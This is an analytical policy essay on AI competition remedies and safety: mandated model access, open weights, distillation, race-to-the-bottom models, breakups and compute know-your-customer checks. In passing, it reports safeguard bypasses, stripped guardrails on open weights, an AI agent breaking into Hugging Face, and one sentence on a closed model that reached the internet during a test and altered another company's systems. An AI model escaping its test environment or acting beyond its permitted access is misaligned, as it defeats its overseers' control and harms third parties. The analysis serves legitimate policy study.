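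Regulatory scrutiny most likely made it easier for Google to abandon its plan to remove the cookies, which had become expensive for the company anyway. The case for blaming the CMA is still stronger than the case for blaming regulators in any of the Apple decisions. Without the commitments, Google could have removed the cookies on its own timetable, and by 2023 Chrome users might have had roughly the protection that Safari users have. But the commitments never required Google to keep cookies, and the delays had other causes. The tools were late, advertisers were reluctant, and Google's own tests had led it to expect losses for the publishers whose advertising it sells.

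## Mandated access to AI models and the spread of dangerous capabilities

Sharing search records or phone permissions mostly endangers the people whose data is involved. An AI model with a hazardous capability could also endanger people who have no connection to it, so an order to share one would raise a harder safety question than the orders against Google and Apple. The risk depends heavily on the form of access, because a developer that shares a model may keep nearly full control of it or lose control entirely.

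### From a hosted service to published weights

Customers usually use a closed model through an API hosted by its developer. Some developers also offer fine-tuning on their servers, which means training the model further on a customer's own examples, such as past insurance claims. Under a right to distil, a customer could train its own model on the original model's answers. The developer could also share the weights, either with one named rival or publicly for anyone to download.

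| Form of access | What the developer can still monitor | What it can refuse | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted interface | Requests and answers, unless it has promised not to keep them | Single requests and whole customers | All future use, at once |
| Fine-tuning on its own servers | The customer's examples and later use | Dangerous examples; an adapted model that fails tests | The adapted model |
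| Right to distil | The requests that produce the training material | Further requests | Nothing that the customer's own model has learned |
| Weights to a named rival | Only what audits reveal | The transfer, if the rival fails agreed conditions | The licence, but it cannot be sure that every copy is gone |
| Weights to everyone | Nothing | Nothing after release | Nothing |

The difference between hosted models and downloadable weights matters most when someone finds a flaw in a model's safeguards. Two months after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, American export controls briefly forced two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable's safeguards, as the security engineer Provos recounts in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (2026). Nobody could have withdrawn the models if thousands of people had already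 downloaded their weights.

Hosting a model does not give its developer perfect control over how it is used. The developer sees less when another company resells the model inside a product, because the requests of many users then arrive from one customer. Fine-tuning can remove safety features from closed models too, as MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, so the developer has to test the adapted model as well as the examples used to fine-tune it.

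Distillation has become the most contested of these forms. It takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the leading American models. In October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to extract Claude's reasoning through its API. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) says the company responded partly by preventing users from altering conversation history. A legal right to distil would force developers to relax such defences for the rivals entitled to it, and the rivals' models might not refuse the requests that the original refuses.

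Forcing developers to publish weights could also discourage them from releasing a model at all. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a developer decides how open to make a model and a specialist company then improves it. At full openness, the developer's payoff is εα₁ − α₀, where α₀ is the model's initial performance, α₁ is its performance after the specialist's work, and ε, between 0 and 1, is the value of the reputation the developer gains. The specialist adds the same amount whatever the starting level, so when ε is below 1 the payoff falls as α₀ rises and eventually turns negative. A developer that had to choose between full openness and no release would then keep its best model to itself. This result assumes that opening a stronger model costs the developer more, and the paper does not analyse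 an order to hand over weights. But its prediction fits what companies do voluntarily. Google, for example, has published the weights of weaker models while charging for its strongest.

### What competition advocates propose

Proposals to open AI models on competition grounds have mainly concerned fair terms of access. In *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, Von Thun and Hanley (2024) want the DMA to cover dominant cloud services and foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build. Gatekeepers would then have to let customers switch providers and connect rival products. They also suggest requiring AI developers to offer open and transparent terms of access. Narechania and Sitaraman's non-discrimination rules would have a similar effect. A developer could meet all of these duties through a hosted service.

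Von Thun and Hanley's approach to computing power, data and platforms draws on common carriage, the old duty of railways and telephone companies to serve all customers on equal terms. According to a legal study they quote, carriers could still turn away suspected thieves and did not have to take passengers to places where their lives would be in danger. A model supplier under a similar duty could presumably refuse a customer it had good reason to suspect of planning an attack.

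None of this is law. The orders against Google require it to open up search records and Android features, but not to supply its Gemini models to competitors. According to Von Thun and Hanley, German, EU and British officials examined deals between large technology companies and AI developers and found that their merger rules did not cover those deals.

American companies that favour open weights are not asking for mandated access either. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July signed by more than 200 companies and organisations, asks Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power. It defends distillation as a widely used technique, but distinguishes it from unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models.

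### The proliferation argument

The case against making a developer publish the weights of a powerful model goes like this:

1. The model has a hazardous capability.
2. Nobody can reverse the release.
3. Users can remove the safeguards from the weights.
4. Attackers cannot get the same capability elsewhere.
5. Attackers would gain more from the release than defenders.
6. Therefore the release would make serious attacks more likely.

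The evidence on hazardous capabilities is stronger for cyber attacks than for biology. Provos connected GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to software he had written for finding flaws. The model produced a complete demonstration of an escape from QEMU, a program that runs one computer inside another. The escape went through a component meant for teaching, which real systems rarely use. Provos is also an expert, so a novice might not get as far.

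In biology, Provos cites an eight-week trial with 153 novices. Of those who could use leading AI models, 5.2 per cent met the main criterion for laboratory work, against 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people against five, too few to support a firm conclusion. The models dated from mid-2025, and participants who used them got further on some intermediate steps. MacCarthy reports that an open Chinese model, with its guardrails removed, answered a researcher who asked how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, though this does not show that its instructions would work.

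The least disputed of the premises is that release is irreversible. The letter's signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published. MacCarthy replies that a government could still order hosting sites such as Hugging Face, and the large cloud companies, to remove a dangerous model. He compares this to gun laws, which work although some criminals ignore them. His proposal would keep ordinary companies away from the model, but a serious attacker needs only one copy on a private machine. Weights that go to a single rival are easier to contain, because a contract can require deletion and an auditor can look for copies. However, the rival's servers become another target for thieves, and a single theft could make the weights available to anyone.

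Removing safeguards from open weights can take only minutes, according to MacCarthy. He rejects this as a reason to excuse open models from safety rules, since people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models. But a developer that finds a bypass in a model on its own servers can fix it for everyone, while a developer that has published its weights cannot. The letter's comparison with open-source software also fails on this point. Community review generally makes open-source code more secure, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* notes, whereas users of open weights can strip out the protections with little effort. Amodei thinks that research on new training methods, some of it Anthropic's, may eventually make open weights safer.

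The most serious objection concerns marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what attackers can already do. Provos says he reproduced findings like those of Mythos with two other Claude models and the open model GLM 5.1. He concludes that finding software flaws depends mostly on how one organises the work, so blocking one model only moves the work to another. He also accuses Anthropic of inconsistency. It presented Mythos as a turning point for security, but when the bypass took its models offline, it stressed that weaker models could reproduce the Amazon researchers' findings.

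Anthropic's two claims are compatible, because the Amazon findings were mostly minor, known flaws that weaker models could be expected to find. Provos's own test is stronger evidence, but a kind of discovery is easier to reproduce after someone has shown that it is possible. His essay also omits each model's success rate and cost, which matter most to an attacker choosing between models.

Defenders can benefit from the same access. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, safeguards on commercial models blocked the company from using them to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack. The open-weight model GLM 5.2, running on Hugging Face's own machines, finished the analysis in hours without sending stolen credentials or other sensitive data to anyone else. However, a developer can fix such refusals without publishing a model's weights by giving verified defenders a version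 with fewer restrictions.

Amodei doubts that wide access favours defenders in every field. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine campaign takes years even in the best case. The letter gives no biological example. Its argument is fairly strong for software, where defenders can search their own code before attackers do, but weak for biology, where knowing about a danger does not make anyone immune to it.

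### How long a lead lasts

The marginal risk of mandating access to a model shrinks as other models catch up with it. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. The same month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that even sceptics rated it about level with the best public models of early 2026.

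These figures may be too favourable to open models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch's index, the four-month gap would become nearly eight months. Averages also hide differences between tasks. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly.

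Even eight months is much shorter than a competition case such as the one over Google's search data, which took about two and a half years. Suppose an authority orders the release of a model's weights *T* months after launch, and open-weight models match the model after *L* months. The order then gives attackers something new for *L* − *T* months, or for no time if *T* is larger. With *L* at 8 and *T* at 30, anyone could have downloaded an equivalent model 22 months before the order took effect.

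The calculation changes for a standing duty that covers every new model as soon as it goes on sale, because *T* is then close to zero and the duty removes the whole lead each time. Defenders would lose the months in which they could use a new model to find and repair flaws before attackers had it. Provos cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that companies fully repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in 2025, and that the median repair took 43 days. He concludes that slow repair is a bigger weakness than access to models. He may be right, but slow repair also makes a head start more valuable.

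The further a leading model is ahead of open models, the more publishing its weights would help both competitors and attackers. If open models have nearly caught up, publication adds little danger but also gives rivals little that they lack. An authority therefore cannot easily argue that an order to publish weights would both transform the market and add no risk.

Voluntary releases already put considerable pressure on prices. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises a November report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American demand on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text through an API. OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around, so its figures exaggerate the share of open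 models in the wider market, although they exclude everyone who runs such models privately.

For the most capable models, a duty to sell hosted access on fair terms would give rivals much of the benefit while letting the developer monitor and cut off misuse. Hosted access would not meet every company's needs, however. Airbnb told the House investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility" compared with open ones. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which it might not have been able to do if Moonshot had offered the model only through its own API.

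### Models that only selected users receive

Developers have recently begun to withhold capabilities from most customers, so authorities now have real cases to consider rather than hypothetical ones. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos could find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, and gave the model only to selected users. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety rules. It sells the public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests and limits the full cyber features to selected users.

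A company excluded from either model could call this a refusal to supply. It would first have to show that the developer is dominant, which is doubtful while several companies release models of similar strength within months of each other. If it did, much would again depend on whom else the developer supplied. Astra's public restrictions apply equally to competitors and other users, which counts in OpenAI's favour. The developer's choice of selected users is more open to abuse, because it may compete with some of the applicants.

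Publishing the criteria for access and giving reasons for each rejection would help to settle such complaints. Apple already has to give reasons when it rejects a request for access to iOS. The *Hilti* rule that public authorities, not dominant firms, should police dangerous products suggests that a regulator should approve the criteria.

Unlike most safety defences, one based on the open-weight lag has an approximate expiry date. Once a downloadable model does equally well on the same cyber tasks, withholding the closed one still keeps the capability from rivals but no longer from attackers. With a lag of four to seven months, an authority that accepted a developer's defence should probably review it about twice a year. It would need to test the withheld capability itself, because an open model can match a closed one on general questions and still be much less reliable at breaking into a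 network.

### OpenAI and Cursor

A company can refuse to supply its AI models for both safety and competitive reasons, as in OpenAI's dispute over Cursor. Cursor lets programmers choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor in August 2026 for $60 billion. SpaceX wanted a coding product that could compete with others such as OpenAI's Codex, and it was already training a model jointly with Cursor, according to Fortune (2026).

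On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new models before then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that Musk's companies had broken contracts before and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also said that Astra gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used its models.

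IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interprets the withdrawal differently, describing it as a gain for Codex and model access as having become "a competitive instrument". It also notes that programmers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys. This weakens a safety justification based on Cursor itself, since the same people could have sent the same requests. The exception for personal keys is more consistent with a concern about SpaceX, which would have had less control over requests billed directly to programmers.

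OpenAI let the November deadline pass and reversed its decision on 2 December. SpaceX had by then renamed the product Grok Build. Under the new agreement, Grok Build offers OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, with stronger protections governing how customers use the models and their outputs, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). OpenAI did not explain the change. The news site TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing, or that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing power, but nothing confirms either guess, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*.

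The reversal suggests that a tighter contract could have met OpenAI's concern from the start. The concern may still have been real, because SpaceX may have agreed to the stricter terms only when it was about to lose the models. The mention of outputs suggests that OpenAI worried about a competitor training on its models' answers, which is mainly a commercial interest. In Europe, a dominant firm in OpenAI's position would have had to explain why it threatened to cut off an existing customer before agreeing on the milder precaution of stricter terms. In the United States, ending a supply relationship of nearly four years is closer to *Aspen Skiing* than most refusals to supply are. But only a monopolist can break the rule applied in that case, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all offer competing coding tools.

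### The Washington dispute over open weights

American politicians argued in the second half of 2026 about whether to restrict open weights. Officials had accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could impose sanctions on those responsible. Reports that some officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models prompted an industry letter. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did so within a day, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. Anthropic did not sign.

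Amodei answered on 27 July that Anthropic had never wanted a ban. He wrote that a ban would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and that it would protect American AI companies from competition. He proposed requiring all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Many supporters of open models think that such tests would also protect the leading AI companies. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that critics including David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, have alleged regulatory capture. Provos makes this argument in the most detail. Anthropic's proposed framework would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.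 These companies would face outside evaluations, and courts could fine them or halt a release.

Provos argues that these rules would exempt small start-ups but cover a well-funded challenger before it had earned anything, while Anthropic has already paid for the evaluators and lawyers the rules would require. Companies that sell more expensive alternatives to open models also have an obvious interest in the rules. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens for GLM 5.2, while Anthropic charges $10 for Fable 5.

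The charge has some force against the spending threshold, which is based on a company's budget rather than on how dangerous its models are. It has less force against testing itself, because a company that can spend $1 billion a year on research can afford an evaluation, and Amodei's proposal would cover Anthropic's own models. Delay is the bigger risk to competition, because a halted release hurts a challenger with one model more than a company with ten. Supporters of open weights also have commercial interests. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to almost anyone who wants to run a model privately.

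By contrast, the testing framework that the White House showed to companies on 4 August leaves out American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which summarises American press reports, says that only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities are to be submitted to the government before release, and only voluntarily. An open model could come under review later if its abilities improved sharply.

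MacCarthy calls the exemption for open-weight models short-sighted. Meta disclosed in August that Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, had reached the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which the framework would apparently not cover. MacCarthy is right that the exemption is backwards for safety, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so a test before release is the last chance to stop it. The exemption also distorts competition, since a developer could avoid scrutiny by publishing its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes the opposite approach, with tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

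By late November the government had not restricted any Chinese model. It was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Uren thought the House report gave few specifics about the growing security risks it warned of, and he preferred its proposal to support American open-weight developers. Such support would increase competition without forcing any company to give up a model. The resulting models would still need a safety test before release, because an attacker can use government-funded weights as easily as weights published under a court order.

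## Breakups, the number of frontier developers and race pressure

Publishing a model's weights puts one capability into more hands. A structural remedy could instead increase the number of companies that build such models, and its opponents fear that those companies would build them less carefully. Their argument goes like this:

1. A breakup or forced sale creates more independent frontier developers.
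2. A developer with more rivals has more reason to move fast, and so to cut its safety work.
3. Less safety work makes a disaster more likely.
4. Therefore the remedy makes a disaster more likely.

Mathematical models of races support the second premise, with some exceptions. The first premise is false for most of the remedies that officials and scholars have proposed for AI companies.

### A race in which caution costs speed

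*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

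A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill counts compared with taking risks. A team that drops every precaution can make up for the widest possible gap in skill if µ is 1, but only a quarter of that gap if µ is 4.

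Suppose no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself, and one team considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = µ / (*en*),

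or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams mean less safety because a team that expects to win only one race in five loses less by being careless than a team that expects to win every second race.

The results change if teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks unless it is strong enough. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is Δ/*e*, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team.

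### Two teams and five

With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of a disaster:

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Extra teams raise the risk sharply when cutting corners can win the race (µ = 1). When skill matters more (µ = 4), the risk is lower throughout, and five teams are slightly safer than two if teams know only their own capability. This is because only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 3.8. Each extra team also has less effect than the one before. When teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and µ is 1,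 a third team raises the risk from 0 to 33 per cent, but an eleventh raises it only from 80 to 82 per cent.

The case with public information is the most instructive for a breakup, because the risk then depends only on the leader's margin. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4, which gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20 per cent risk. A new company too weak to reach second place leaves that risk unchanged. But if an authority splits the leader into two halves that each keep the parent's capability, the lead and the winner's safety level both fall to zero. In practice each half would have fewer people and chips, and an existing rival might overtake both. Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, similarly argues that competitive pressure in general peaks when rivals are evenly matched and disappears when one is so far ahead that effort makes no difference.

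The model leaves out much that restrains real companies, including customers, regulators and lawsuits. It also treats safety as purely a disadvantage until the race ends, although unreliable products lose sales long before then.

### What later models change

The most relevant later model holds the industry's resources fixed, because splitting a company does not create chips or researchers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, dividing the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm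 than good, because a disaster caused by a rival would harm them anyway.

In the same model, an additional developer can sometimes help. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a government-funded developer that put safety first could lead private firms to behave more cautiously. The effect of adding a developer therefore depends on its priorities as well as on the number of developers. A company created by a court order would probably have ordinary investors and incentives.

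Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attaches numbers to the argument. He asks how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer accepts it. With *N* developers, the monthly threshold is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the rate at which the developer discounts future profits, κ is how much a month's lead improves its odds of winning the market, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value. The first term grows with *N* because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and the second because there are more rivals to take the prize from. The threshold is 5.0 per cent with two developers, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two, 75 with three, and 81 with four or five.

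Gan took the 75 per cent for three developers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rest of the model to it, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that each added developer brings its own computing power, which describes a new entrant better than a breakup. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger, some may slow down as the number grows, but the total risk still rose in every case he calculated, from one developer to five.

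Gan's model poses a problem for anyone who opposes access remedies on safety grounds. If every developer published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose jointly, which cuts the risk to about 6 per cent. But the model covers loss of control over AI, not misuse by attackers, and it leaves out foreign rivals, who would also read the findings.

Even two selfish firms can hold back from racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can see and respond to each other's moves, where a disaster would end the profits of both. They race when the danger is low. When it is high, both hold back until safety research catches up, and in between either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if a company can hide its progress for a while. Cartels also last longest when they have few members who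 can watch one another, so a competition authority will tend to distrust the conditions that make restraint possible.

According to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), similar technology also makes a race worse. The paper models two firms deciding whether to release an AI product now or test it first. If the products are alike, then when one is safe the other probably is too, so a firm that tests first is more likely to find a successful rival already in the market. The two halves of a divided developer would start with the same model, so their products would be nearly identical. The opposite problem can also occur, when each firm holds back a useful product to let the other take the risk of trying it out.

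### What the proposed remedies would change

In November 2024, the American government and a group of states asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell its AI investments and make no new ones. Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025) explains that they thought AI companies might become rivals in search, so owning parts of them could help Google protect its monopoly. ITIF (2024), which opposed the clause, quotes it as covering any stake in a "rival query-based AI product". PYMNTS's *DOJ Proposal in Antitrust Case Aims to Undo Google-Anthropic Partnership* reports that officials meant it to include Google's investment in Anthropic.

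An AI company in which Google had invested told the court in February 2025 that forcing Google to sell its stake would lower the company's market value, hamper its work on new products and strengthen its much larger rivals. The government dropped its request for a forced sale on 7 March. The Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) cites a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", without specifying them, and asks only for advance notice of new investments. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025) reported that Google could therefore keep its Anthropic shares.

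The sale would not have added a developer, because Anthropic already was one. It would have changed who owned some of Anthropic's shares and removed Google as a source of funding. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, less funding slows a firm down. More funding for each firm lowers the risk when there are few firms, because it pays for safety as well as speed, but raises the risk when there are many.

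Google's stake also lets it profit from Anthropic's success, which lowers what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A forced sale would raise it again. Competition officials object to such stakes for the same reason, since a company that profits when its rival wins has less reason to compete with it. The effect is probably small, because Google has other rivals and gains far more from its own models than from a minority holding.

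Narechania and Sitaraman's structural separation would reach further, because it could bar cloud companies from owning AI models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63 per cent of the cloud market, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains. Under such a rule, Google would have to give up either its cloud business or its Gemini models. If it gave up Gemini, the number of frontier developers would stay the same, and the new company would lose Google's money and in-house computing. If the rule also banned investments, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose some of their largest backers.

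Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that these partnerships lower the barriers to entry. Cloud companies supply capital and infrastructure, model developers supply expertise, and most developers work with several clouds. If he is right, strict separation could leave fewer developers, and the race argument would then support separation. Barnett opposes intervention in AI markets generally, and his evidence stops at the end of 2025. Over time, separation might also increase the number of developers, since a cloud company without its own model has no reason to favour one developer over another.

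Of the structural remedies discussed here, only splitting a developer's research staff and models between two companies would certainly satisfy the first premise, and none of these proposals includes that. The number of developers is more likely to depend on mergers. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can help in some circumstances. Blocking a merger between two leading developers keeps a competitor in the race, so the race argument is a more practical objection to merger control than to breakups.

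One more company would also matter less if there are already many. *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the largest supplier of models on OpenRouter has 19 per cent of usage. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, is near 1,150, below the 1,800 at which American officials call a market highly concentrated. Of the 164 frontier models in the study's 2025 sample, Chinese organisations released 79 and American organisations released 68. But a count of models does not measure how close the developers are to the frontier, which matters more in the race models.

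### Signs of race pressure

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, it dropped the promise for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. This is the clearest example of a company relaxing a safety commitment because of rivals. It also closely resembles the public-information version of the race model, because the company's caution depends on its lead and not on the number of competitors.

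The change is weaker evidence of what rivals force a company to do, because pausing is expensive and competition is a respectable reason to give for abandoning a promise to pause. Gan's model partly supports Anthropic's reasoning. When one of three developers slows to the jointly chosen pace, the other two slow only a little, and risk falls by 27 per cent of the reduction that a rule binding everyone would bring. Even so, one company's restraint has a large benefit in the model, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 per cent.

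More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which urges the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI. Fudenberg and Koh write that Amodei called for pacing in September and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. They also mention critics who suspect regulatory capture, as critics did in the dispute over open weights. Bueno de Mesquita suggests a motive between public spirit and self-protection: a company may want industry-wide rules because they let it be careful without falling behind.

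The letter shows that many specialists believe developers are moving too fast, but it doesn't show that competition is the cause. The companies' behaviour is better evidence on that question. In late September, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no limit on speed. Companies that support pacing in principle have so far committed only to measures that let each of them go as fast as before.

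Some of the race pressure comes from rivals that American and European authorities cannot break up or merge. Lawfare quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, saying of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Vice-President Vance has warned that pausing could leave Americans dependent on Chinese AI. If competition with China sets the pace, neither adding American developers nor limiting their number would change the pressure much.

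### The safety case against concentration

A single developer has nobody to race, but it can still be careless. Choi and colleagues begin with a monopolist that pays for only part of the harm its product might do and receives only part of the benefit. Its decision to release matches society's interest only if

(total harm − the firm's liability) / the firm's liability = consumers' benefit / the firm's profit.

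If the firm would pay for a tenth of the harm, the left side is 9, so the firm will be too eager to release unless consumers gain at least nine times as much as it does. No company could pay for a catastrophe, so its liability would be a small fraction of the damage. A monopoly would therefore need outside supervision too.

That supervision may be harder to provide, because a sole owner of the most capable AI could gain so much influence over an economy, an army or an election that no government would dare to restrain it. No rival would have comparable systems with which to resist. This danger is mostly missing from the race models, which count any AI that works as its maker intended as a success, whatever the maker intended. Someone who thinks domination by one company is nearly as bad as a disaster should accept a good deal of race pressure to avoid it. But the comparison also depends on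 how likely each outcome is, which nobody has measured.

Concentration also makes failures larger, for AI models as for cloud services. Suppose each supplier has a 2 per cent chance of a serious failure each year. If one supplier serves everybody, there is a 2 per cent chance that all users lose service. If four independent suppliers serve a quarter of users each, the chance of at least one failure rises to about 8 per cent, but all four would fail in the same year only about once in six million years. The average share of users affected is the same, but with four suppliers, users of a failed system can switch to another.

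This protection depends on suppliers being different, and the two halves of a divided company would share faults for some time after a breakup. It also works only against harm limited to a supplier's own users. If any one developer's mistake could endanger everybody, four developers are four possible sources of disaster, and the other three can't serve as backups when one fails.

Rivals can also find each other's mistakes, as when Amazon researchers reported the way around Fable's safeguards. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes this in a race model where teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and a team that skips precautions may be found out and earn nothing. If one of two teams doubles its speed by cutting safety while the other stays careful, its share rises from a half to two-thirds. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and any final prize, a chance of exposure above 25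 per cent is enough to deter it. If one of five teams does the same, its share rises from a fifth to a third, and deterring it takes a chance above 40 per cent.

More rivals therefore make cheating more tempting, but also more likely to be exposed. If each rival independently has a 20 per cent chance of exposing a careless team, the chance of exposure is 20 per cent with two teams, which is too low to deter cheating, and 59 per cent with five, which is high enough. This works only if rivals can examine one another's work. They can test an AI system once it is on sale, but much of the danger in the race models arises earlier, while the developer is still training the system or using it internally.

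## Access to computing power and customer identity checks

A company that rents out chips can notice a large training run while it is under way, whereas rivals can usually test an AI system only once it is on sale. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, and many developers rent them from a cloud provider. The provider knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, but it usually cannot see what the customer is computing.

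California's law on frontier models applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but perhaps only 40 per cent of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs about 32,000 of these chips for three months. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer, but few companies can supply computing power on this scale. Amazon had 28 per cent of the world cloud market in early 2026, Microsoft 21 and Google 14, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*.

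Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the American government require cloud providers to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, as banks do, by verifying customers' identities and watching for signs of misuse. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Officials would keep adjusting a threshold of computing power so that the scheme covered frontier developers and exempted most others. The scheme would miss companies that train in their own data centres, such as Google and Meta, and would detect little distillation, which needs far fewer chips.

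Competition specialists object to the same concentration. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) calls computing resources a chokepoint that lets large technology companies pick winners and losers among AI developers. Its first policy goal is more competition among providers. Having only a few suppliers makes it easier for officials to watch customers, but also easier for the suppliers to exploit those customers.

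### What competition authorities are changing

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets business customers leave a cloud provider with at most two months' notice. The provider must normally complete the move within 30 days. It may charge no more than its costs for the move, and nothing from 12 January 2027. Providers may still charge customers who use several clouds at once for moving data between them, but only at cost.

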